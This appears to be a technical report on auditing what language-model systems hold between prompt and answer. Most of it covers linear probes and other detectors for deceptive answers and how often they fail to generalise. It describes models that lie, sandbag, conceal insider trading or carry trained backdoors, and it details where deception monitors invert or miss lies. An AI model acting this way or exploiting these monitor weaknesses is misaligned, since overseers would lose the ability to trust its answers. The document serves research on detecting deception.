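# Auditing what happens between prompt and answer in language-model systems

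## What lies between a prompt and an answer, and who can look at it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, a small piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude wrap such a model in ordinary software. Between receiving a message and showing the reply, the software and the model use or produce material that the sender normally never sees: instructions from the company running the product, notes on earlier conversations, documents from a database, millions of internal numbers, and often several pages of written reasoning. In this report, an intermediate representation is anything the system holds during this time that can shape the answer. Auditing one means checking a claim about it, for instance that a hidden instruction does not lead the system to treat some users worse than others.

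Testing only the finished replies is cheaper and is enough for many purposes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describe it as fast, inexpensive and easy to scale. But a finite set of test prompts shows only what the system did on those prompts, not how it produced its replies. Two systems can give the same reply for different reasons, and only one of them may still give it when circumstances change.

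### One message, step by step

*Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 position paper by Neumann and Singh, follows a message through an imaginary mental-health chatbot. A user types "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A memory function fetches the user's recent messages, which concern project deadlines and late-night work. Because those messages are about work, the part of the software that holds the therapeutic guidelines switches on the protocol for workplace counselling. A safety filter then combines these signals with its own risk rules and escalates the case as potential burnout.

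So three words that might have reflected one bad afternoon have become a high-priority case. Neumann and Singh add that the escalation may be appropriate, even desirable. The chatbot is hypothetical, so the example isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it makes the order of events easy to see. Each part works on whatever the previous part passed along. If the memory function had fetched messages about a bereavement, the guidelines would have led to another protocol and the filter would have weighed other signals. An engineer who tested each part separately could find them all working as designed and still not know why this user got this reply.

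The model finally receives one long text. It typically contains rules from the model's developer, then a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or the deployer places ahead of the conversation), then the fetched memories, and near the end the user's three words. The deployer is the company that builds a product on someone else's model. OpenAI ranks these sources in a "chain of command", in which its own platform-level rules outrank the deployer's instructions, and the deployer's instructions outrank the user's. A rule that the user cannot see can therefore override a preference that the user has stated. In the chatbot, the safety rules process the model's output as well as its input.

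Neumann and Singh distinguish four groups that shape what happens between a prompt and an answer: the developers of the model, the integrators who set policies for a particular product, the specialists who supply guidelines and terminology, and the end users who adjust their own settings. They argue that each group usually sees only its own part of the process. In one of their examples, a physician using a diagnostic tool may not know that a privacy filter, a terminology standardiser and a knowledge base have each altered the question before the model receives it. When the answer is wrong, the physician cannot tell which of them caused the error.

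Neumann and Singh use "middle layers" to mean the system prompt, memory, document retrieval and safety filters, and complain that existing audits pass over them. Researchers who study neural networks use "layer" to mean a processing step inside the network. From here on, "layer" means only a step inside the network, and the parts Neumann and Singh describe are called "components".

### Inside the model

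The software first cuts the assembled text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the network updates layer by layer. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer.

A layer in a standard language model does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens in the text, and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to the list and overwrites nothing. Barez and colleagues write this as

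$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has added its share. Follow the equation back to the start and the activation at any layer equals the token's original list plus everything that every layer so far has added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

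Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A 500-token prompt therefore produces about 66 million numbers before the model writes the first word of its reply.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) examine what successive layers of a model do. They ran "Diana, Princess of Wales" through a 40-layer model and took the activation for "Wales" after each layer. They inserted each activation into a second prompt that led the model to describe whatever the activation stood for, and an automated scorer compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. For the names of people, places and films that they tried, the descriptions usually came to match the right entity somewhere in the first 20 layers. The scorer was itself a language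 model, so the exact layer is less reliable than the general pattern.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in the same way before it answers, and each token of that reasoning becomes input for what follows.

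Activations hold much more information than the next token reveals. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that recovered from activations the grammatical structure of a sentence, facts about the world, whether a statement is true, and in some cases the correct answer when the model's output was made up. This information is the main reason to look inside a model, but it is also a source of error, because what an early layer adds to the running sum can remain to the end even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover".

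### What an audit is, and what auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any systematic test of a system against a stated claim, and this looser sense covers most of the work in later sections. In either sense, it is useful to ask who did the checking, what claim they checked, and how much they could see.

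The field has a standard vocabulary for the last point. The left and middle columns below follow Brundage and colleagues' definitions, and the right column applies them to the imaginary chatbot.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Whether an account with a history of work messages gets escalated more often than a new account |
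| Grey-box | Also written reasoning, token probabilities or some activations | Whether the reasoning mentions deadlines, and how close the decision was |
| White-box | All activations, the weights (the network's learned numbers) and the architecture | Whether the activations contain a judgement about burnout, and whether deleting it changes the reply |
| Outside-the-box | Logs, source code, documentation, training data | Which component added which text, and in what order |

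The first three kinds of access are cumulative, while outside-the-box access is separate from them. This separation matters for a system made of components. An auditor who had only the chatbot's model, with all its weights, could compute any activation for any text but would not know what text the product places before the user's words. The auditor would also need the system prompt and the run record, which logs what each component did during one use.

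The boundaries are also less sharp than the names suggest. Brundage and colleagues count written reasoning and token probabilities as grey-box in their definitions, but include both at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels for audits, where they label the access black-box.

In practice, outsiders see little. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most evaluators get the same public access as any customer, and that early access to a model seldom begins more than a few weeks before launch. A few organisations have had more access: two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two non-profits that test advanced models, METR and Apollo Research. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even these organisations had received only testing through the ordinary programming interface, some internal documents, written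 reasoning, one staff interview, private assurances from the company, and model versions with most of the safety training left out. Evaluators also face low rate limits and developers who update the model during a test.

Each of the proposed assurance levels comes with a particular kind of access. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000; the first such audits had already been done. The next level requires grey-box access, months of work and $1 million or more, and Brundage and colleagues thought it achievable by early to mid-2026. White-box access begins only at the third level, which they expected in early 2027 at the soonest, and only if significant investment began quickly. They consider the cost estimates very uncertain. The late arrival of white-box access helps explain why outsiders who want to study activations mostly work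 on models whose weights anyone can download, while studies of activations in closed commercial models come mainly from the companies that own them.

Nothing in this account suggests that outside auditors had a legal right to see a model's internals. Developers decided whether to grant access, and its terms were set in confidential contracts between developer and evaluator. Brundage and colleagues compare which risks the main legal texts cover, which is a separate question from who may inspect a model's activations. In their reading, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers what they call emergent social phenomena. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover emergent social phenomena.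 That last group includes emotional dependence on a chatbot and the facilitation of self-harm, so the most obvious dangers of a mental-health chatbot fall outside both state laws.

The scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues would also leave out the company behind the chatbot, because it covers only companies that develop the most advanced models or significantly extend them, not firms that merely build on such models. Security researchers sometimes have to break a product's terms of use to test it, and they apparently cannot count on legal protection when they do, since Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create "safe harbors" that would protect people who do this in good faith.

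### Decodable, used, helpful

The same three questions apply to each case in the following sections. Is the information there? Does the system use it? Does showing it to a person help them judge the system?

Information is decodable if some reader can recover it from the representation. A system prompt or a fetched memory is trivially decodable, since anyone who has the log can read the text. Decoding activations takes a tool, most often a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from the numbers. A probe's success can be misleading. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may instead be recognising particular words that happen to go with one category or the other.

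Information is used if removing or changing it alters the answer. For a component the test is simple in principle. The auditor deletes the memory, sends the same message again and compares the replies. For activations, Barez and colleagues describe an equivalent. A simple probe for a yes-or-no property defines a direction $w$ in the space of activations, and the auditor subtracts from the activation $h$ whatever part of it lies along that direction:

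$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The model then continues from $\tilde{h}$. If its answers change or get markedly worse, the deleted information probably contributed to them, though an imprecise deletion can also damage neighbouring information and exaggerate the effect. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information, because it may hold a copy elsewhere. Researchers therefore also run a swap, known as activation patching. They insert the relevant part of the activation from a prompt that has the property into a run on a prompt that lacks it, and check whether the answer changes.

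Information can be decodable from a model's activations without being used in a particular decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor is studying how the chatbot decides to escalate. A probe on the activations at a middle layer distinguishes users who write British English from users who write American English, and classifies 97 of 100 messages correctly. The auditor deletes that information from the activations and sends the same 100 messages again. The chatbot escalates the same 31 cases as before, so this test gives no evidence that the escalation decision uses spelling. If the auditor had relied on the probe alone, the report might have accused the chatbot of sorting patients by nationality. The finding applies only to escalation. The same deletion might well change the chatbot's own spelling from "organise" to "organize".

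Real experiments find the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance, so the right answer was usually present in the model's activations. The wrong answers are the evidence that the model didn't use this information. That evidence is less direct than a deletion test, but it is hard to explain away.

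Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count very accurately from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. An audit that relied on probes alone could raise a false alarm about the final layer and overlook the middle layers. These were vision models on a narrow task, so it remains open how common either error is in large language models.

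Even good answers to the technical questions do not show whether the information helps anyone, because that depends on how people respond to it. If the chatbot's makers add a panel that reads "Escalated because of recent messages about work," the statement could be true and the user might still ignore it, misread it, or trust the system more simply because it offers reasons. The panel helps if people who see it judge the system more accurately than people who do not, for example by contesting mistaken escalations and accepting sound ones.

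### Studying the people

Researchers have four main ways of finding out, and each supports a different kind of claim.

A survey that asks a sensible sample of people the same questions can show how common a belief or wish is, such as what share of the chatbot's users know that it keeps their old messages. But it records what people report, and people often misjudge what they would do with information they have never had.

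Interviews involve far fewer people but last longer. They are the best way to learn how a clinician actually sets up the counselling guidelines, or what a user took the word "escalated" to mean. They also regularly turn up problems that researchers had not thought to ask about, but fifteen interviews are too few to show how widespread those problems are.

Researchers need a controlled experiment to show that the panel itself makes a difference. They randomly assign participants to a version with or without the panel, then compare the two groups on an outcome chosen beforehand, such as the number of wrong escalations that participants catch. Random assignment lets them conclude that the panel caused the difference. That conclusion applies to the people and tasks in the experiment, and paid volunteers who evaluate someone else's conversation may behave quite differently from a person in distress.

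Expert annotation asks specialists to label material according to a written scheme. Three clinicians might each read the same 200 escalated conversations and mark which escalations were warranted. The other methods need a standard like this to count wrong escalations. Agreement among the annotators is also a result. If trained clinicians split evenly on half the cases, a claim that the filter is 90% accurate means little. Annotation doesn't measure how users respond.

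Neumann and Singh would like these methods combined with technical ones, for example in studies that track what each component changes and also measure the effect on users. They raise one difficulty with any attempt to show people more of the system: a description of the safety components that helps a user understand a refusal may also help an attacker get around it.

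## Probing hidden layers for deceptive answers

A language model can give a false answer because it has the facts wrong, or despite its activations holding the right answer. A reader may see no difference between the two replies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by defining a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. If that belief leaves a trace in the activations, a probe could catch lies that nobody could catch from the transcript.

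Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta, and their probes did extremely well. Most of the later work in this section tests how far those results generalize.

### How the 2025 probe works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two sets of examples, both much simpler than the situations they wanted to monitor. They took one set, made up of instructed pairs, from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses the same set and reports 306 pairs. Each pair combines one true fact, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest one. The model processes the same sentence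 after each instruction, so differences in the wording of the answer can't affect the comparison. Because every fact is true, the "deceptive" half of the set contains no false statements.

The other set comes from short role-play scenarios in which the model's character either tells the truth or deceives someone. The model does write deceptive text in this set, but only because the scenario requires it.

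For each token of a response, the researchers took the activation after layer 22. In this model an activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 on tokens from deceptive examples and close to 0 on tokens from honest ones. With 8,192 weights and only 306 facts, many settings of the weights would fit the training examples, so training also penalises large weights. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) follow this method closely on other models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed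 for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They first rescale the activations to a common range and set the penalty strength to 10.

There is no theory for choosing which layer to read, so researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. Casademunt and colleagues chose layer 47 in a model with 32 billion weights and layer 20 in one with 8 billion. The choice can determine the result, as the later tests show. If researchers pick the layer using data that resembles the test data, the probe will look better than it is.

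A monitor needs one verdict per answer, so the token scores have to be combined. The usual method is a plain average over the $T$ tokens of the response. Because the probe is linear, averaging the totals before the final conversion gives the same number as applying the probe once to the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \bar{h} + b$$

Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens in an answer reduces noise, but it can also hide a short lie. For example, if a 200-token answer contains a 20-token lie whose tokens score 4 each, and the other 180 tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.5, which is on the honest side.

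A simpler way to find a direction needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the activations of the deceptive examples, averages those of the honest examples, and subtracts:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} h_i - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} h_j$$

$D$ and $H$ are the two groups, and the score of a new activation is its projection onto $d$, the difference between the groups' mean activations. This direction cannot be tuned to quirks of individual examples the way a fitted probe can, but if the two groups differ in tone as well as honesty, it will partly reflect tone. Barez and colleagues describe a successful use of this method by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a model deliberately trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. They computed a direction from a few unrelated pairs, such as answering "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous,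 and this direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. With 10 answers of each kind there are 100 pairings, and if the deceptive answer scores higher in 96 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5. If the value is below 0.5, the detector tends to rank honest answers above deceptive ones, and researchers say that it inverts.

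Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on situations unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on an illegal tip and then writes a report to a manager. In a follow-up, the manager asks directly about inside information. Another setting tests sandbagging, here deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers nonetheless judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

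### What a flag is worth

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive and that a monitor checks 100,000 answers. Of the 100 deceptive answers the probe catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. So 95 of 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. With $\pi$ for the share of answers that are deceptive, $r$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

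$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Improving the catch rate from 95% to 99% barely changes the share of flags that are correct, because most flags fall on honest answers. Cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the flags correct. The share of answers that are deceptive matters just as much. In a test designed to provoke lies, where perhaps 1 answer in 10 is deceptive, 91% of the original probe's flags would be correct. So a probe can perform well in an evaluation and then produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where deception is rarer.

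A flag that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. Someone who reads the 1,094 flagged answers will find 95 lies, while someone who reads 1,094 answers at random will find about one. Many false alarms are acceptable if a flag only leads to a second, more laborious check, but not if it is enough to block the answer or accuse the model of lying.

The calculation also assumes that the 1% holds wherever the monitor runs, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this kind of probe at the middle layer of the same Llama model and calibrated it more strictly, setting a separate threshold for each test set so that the probe flagged 1% of that set's honest answers. It then caught 32% of the lies on average. If 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 3% of its flags would be right. The best of the six detectors they compared this way caught 47%.

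### What a good score proves

Before there were deception probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), who were probing for grammatical properties, pointed out that a probe can succeed by learning the task itself, whether or not the model represents the property. They proposed a control task, in which the researcher keeps the activations, replaces the real labels with random ones, and trains the same kind of probe again. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

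In an invented example, an auditor has 300 questions and 20 answers to each, some honest and some deceptive. For the control task, the auditor tosses a coin for each question and gives all 20 of its answers the same random label, so a probe can only predict the labels by recognising individual questions. On held-out answers to the same questions, a linear probe scores 90% on deception and 60% on the coin tosses, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 30 points. A small neural network probe scores 94% and 91%, for a selectivity of 3 points. The network is more accurate but provides much weaker evidence, because it memorises questions almost as well as it detects deception.

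The usual argument for simple probes is that when only a complicated probe can recover a property, it is hard to tell whether the model represented the property or the probe computed it from partial information. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed penalising complex probes, so that a property counts as better encoded when a simpler probe can extract it. Barez and colleagues add that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement whatever process a researcher has in mind. A linear probe can still mislead, but in fewer ways. It also answers only the yes-or-no question it was trained for, whereas the tools in the next section turn an activation into sentences.

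Selectivity doesn't measure whether the model uses the property. The deletion test described earlier, which Elazar and colleagues (2021) called amnesic probing, does. Deleting a single direction is rarely enough, so researchers train a probe, remove its direction from all the activations, and repeat with a fresh probe until a new one does no better than chance. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used this repeated removal on models arguing for true or false answers to factual questions. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion weights, and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. An auditor who deleted only one direction would have left most of the information in place. Deleting 100 is more likely to damage unrelated abilities, so a fair test compares the result with that of deleting 100 random directions.

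Barez and colleagues draw their current standards for probing studies largely from this older work. They ask researchers to report control-task baselines, use the least expressive probe that suffices, and test causal relevance by deletion or swapping. They also ask researchers to show results across layers, including the best one, to distinguish claims about encoding from claims about use, and to repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

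Deception research has mostly not tested whether the directions that probes find affect a model's answers. The closest recent work is a small steering experiment by Al Zami and colleagues. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, whereas amnesic probing removes one. In 27 role-play scenarios, a system prompt gave Llama an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Without steering, the model's average disclosure score was 0.48, on a scale from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure). The researchers then added a direction computed by difference in means from deceptive and honest personas, and the score fell to 0.20. Random directions had no such effect. Adding the direction of a probe trained on instructed pairs lowered the score by only 0.09, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The evidence is thin, because the experiment used one steering strength, one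 answer per scenario and one AI system as the rater, but it suggests that a direction can be good for detecting deception without having much influence on it.

A more basic problem is that a probe trained on instructed pairs may learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. In the single-author preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) built a similar set for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, with system prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers. In 29 to 41% of the examples meant to be deceptive, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly. In the two sizes where Kumar compared them, the probe scored these correct answers as deceptive just as confidently as the actual lies, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both. It was evidently detecting that the model had been told to lie. Kumar allows that this might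 reflect an intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring, but thinks simple recognition of the prompt fits the results better. The same explanation could apply to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' pairs, which use identical true sentences, though it applies less to their role-play set.

### Lies the probe had not met

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by the four open-weight models under test. In some datasets, a system prompt tells the model to lie. In others, the model conceals insider trading or tries to win a game by convincing someone. Two use models that the researchers had trained to lie. The benchmark includes a probe in the 2025 style, trained on instructed pairs and read at layer 20. On most of the datasets, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the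 share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was near chance.

The worst result came from a dataset in which the model sees a hazardous multiple-choice question and has to say whether it knows the answer, which the researchers had already confirmed it did. In nearly all of the lies (125 of 139 for Llama), the model denied knowing. The layer-20 probe's AUROC was 0.12, meaning it scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 88% of the time.

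Al Zami and colleagues analysed this dataset and found that moving a probe from layer 20 to layer 40, with the same training, raised its AUROC from 0.109 to 0.936. Yet at the benchmark's threshold, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. This is possible because AUROC only compares answers within the dataset, and all of these answers, lies included, scored below the threshold.

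The score of 0.936 is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers scored the same answers with 1,000 random directions, and the best few per cent reached 0.926 or more. Almost all of the lies are denials of knowledge and almost all of the honest answers are claims to know, so many arbitrary directions can separate the two groups by wording. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives 0.916. The random directions serve much the same purpose as control tasks in the older work.

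To remove differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials on Llama. Random directions now reached 0.733, and the layer-40 probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.779. They also built a direction from 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, by writing the same denial after each and computing the difference in means. That direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, where random directions reached 0.755. On Qwen it barely exceeded the random range, and on Gemma it did not, though Gemma had only 34 lies to test. The activations in at least some models therefore contain some information about whether a denial is true, beyond its wording. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions,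 so the topic of the question could still account for part of the difference.

The insider-trading result is more troubling, because the 2025 probes had done so well on a similar scenario. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs and read it at layer 40, and it inverted on the benchmark's insider-trading set. The transcripts and the layer both differ from those of 2025, and either could be responsible. But the scenarios are close enough that an auditor would probably have expected the probe to work.

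The same probe did better, scoring 0.971, on another collection of Llama's own lies and honest answers, which the UK AI Security Institute had labelled for belief. So a current probe can still reach the 2025 range on lies it has not seen, but nobody seems able yet to predict which ones it will do well on.

### Is narrow training data to blame?

The obvious reply is that the probes were trained on too little variety, since three hundred facts preceded by an instruction are a poor sample of deception. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that only much larger and more diverse datasets can settle whether probes generalise. In four recent studies that bear on this, probes scored high on the kind of lie in their training data and lower elsewhere.

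| Study | Detector | Same kind of lie | Other kinds of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Zami and colleagues | Probe on Llama-3.3-70B, trained on one dataset | 0.983 | 0.732 on average |
| Kumar | Probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 and 0.147 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on role-play | not reported | 0.606 to 0.874 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 models | 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

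Kumar makes the strongest case that probes are fragile because of their training data. A probe trained on neutral text fell to an average AUROC of 0.485 on the largest Gemma model when the system prompt also asked for a style, such as pirate talk or sarcasm. After Kumar added examples in four styles to the training set, the probe reached 0.983 on four other styles. The effect of the added styles looks smaller in the paper's own tables. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at that layer the probe trained without extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the unseen ones. Most of the recovery seems to have come from the change of layer, with the varied data adding about 0.06. The experiments also cover only one kind of lie in different styles, so they don't address transfer between kinds of deception, where the same model's probes scored as low as 0.147.

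*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested the 2025 paper's datasets on a much smaller Llama model. Probes trained on the target data reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was in the activations. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on the insider-trading report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then broke the role-play activations down into the 100 directions along which they varied most, and searched for a small set on which a role-play probe would transfer. Using 8 to 15 directions raised the probe's score to 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on sandbagging, with its weights still learned only from role-play. This suggests that the role-play data contained what the probe needed, but the probe had mixed it with features specific to role-play.

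The search used labelled examples of the same lies it was supposed to generalise to, which an auditor facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. Yoo and Skapars tried to do without them by having a language model describe each direction in words and rate how general it sounded. The 19 directions it rated highest scored 0.881 on the insider-trading report and 0.662 on sandbagging, a real improvement on the first task and a slight one on the second. Yoo and Skapars did not check whether deleting these directions changes what the probed model does.

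More realistic training data helps too. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies, and it averaged 0.100 higher over five Liars' Bench datasets than the probe trained on instructed pairs. They also expanded their persona method, in which a model role-plays honest and deceptive characters, from 30 shared questions to 150, most of them written to cover different topics, formats and types of manipulation. The diverse questions did no better than the same number of extra questions in the original form, and pooling all 150 gave a worse direction (0.881) than the best single family of questions (0.911).

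The method's results also varied across models. The researchers' best persona direction, which used no labelled lies, transferred better than a probe fitted to a single dataset on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen. They suspected that Qwen had played its roles badly, but the direction still failed after they got the model to stay in character far more often.

The largest test comes from Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some of these, models deny abilities they have, adopt a user's wrong opinion, or explain an answer without mentioning the hint that led them to it. To identify lies, the researchers asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, looked for contradictions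 between the answers, and had GPT-5 review the candidates, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors instead of probes. They trained each model to read a transcript and answer whether it had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the new types, barely above what the model scored when asked before fine-tuning. Combining more datasets in training did not improve performance on new types, and most of the gain came within the first 400 examples. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. Training on one kind of claimed inability (a model denying that it could produce ASCII drawings) did carry over to another (a model playing chess badly on purpose), which suggests that transfer depended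 on surface similarity.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest several possible problems that more data would not fix. A model that picks an answer because of a hint and then writes a justification may have no access to the real cause, and so cannot report it. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, in which a model that is unsure of an answer follows the user's framing without any plan to mislead. A model playing a company spokesperson may not, while in that role, hold the belief it is supposed to be contradicting. If any of these explanations is right, the label "lie" covers several different internal conditions, and there is no single condition for a detector trained on all of them to find. The study does not prove this, and the noisy labels make it hard to test. The researchers also note that methods working directly on activations might do better than theirs.

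The evidence partly supports the reply. Better data and a better choice of layer clearly fix some failures, particularly those caused by changes of style. They have not yet produced a detector that works reliably on kinds of deception absent from its training set, and in the study with the most varied data, the variety did not help.

### Probing the model or asking it

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran a month-long lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest. The contest used Cadenza's definition of lying, and the Fabric gives researchers remote access to the activations of large models. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted lie detectors, competing for a $50,000 prize pool. In the black-box track, a detector could read each conversation, question the suspect model freely and use a small trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, it could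 also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Detectors had no internet access and had 30 minutes to process each dataset of 400 conversations.

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, led for most of the month and has described the results. On the two public validation datasets, the organisers' baseline probe in the 2025 style averaged an AUROC of 0.644, and the baseline judge, which read only text, averaged 0.758. EleutherAI's text-only method reached 0.926. In this method, the trusted judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge, breaks the suspect's reply into factual claims, and then decides whether the reply is deceptive. Adding access to the suspect's internals raised the score to 0.945.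 A team from Groningen overtook both entries on the last day, with roughly 0.95 on text alone and 0.97 with internals.

Looking inside the model improved both teams' results by about 0.02, and little of EleutherAI's gain can have come from probing. Its main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation as if from outside, ask whether the last reply had been honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Auditors call this grey-box access. The team also trained an activation probe, but used it only for conversations involving tools in which the judge had found no factual claim to check. All five linear probes the team tested inverted on at least one dataset outside their training data.

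Probes did better on the contest's held-out test, which used ten further datasets. Al Zami and colleagues later scored several detectors on the eight datasets they could read. A probe trained on instructed pairs and read at the middle layer averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth of 30 entries. Their more elaborate combination of persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657 and would have come sixteenth. The leading entries again had the suspect model judge its own transcript. Fifth place is quite good for a calculation that needs only one multiplication per number in an activation, but 0.784 is still far below 0.96.

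Other work also finds that simply asking a model whether an answer is deceptive is hard to beat. Casademunt and colleagues looked for lies that nobody had planted for research, using Chinese models trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had the facts. When the researchers showed a model its own answer as though another model had written it, it judged the answer nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on instructed pairs did about as well in the smaller of two Qwen models and worse in the larger, though they needed far less computation. The probes had some advantage, because the researchers had picked the best of ten instruction wordings and the best layer partly on questions of the same kind. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that models judged lies better when asked about "the AI in this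 conversation" than when asked about themselves, and that their largest model reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any special training.

Giving a probe's scores to a monitor that already reads the text seems to help the monitor a little. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured this improvement in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* and called it weak but encouraging. They tested the monitor's judgement, not whether such scores help the person using a system. A later section takes up that question with trait scores.

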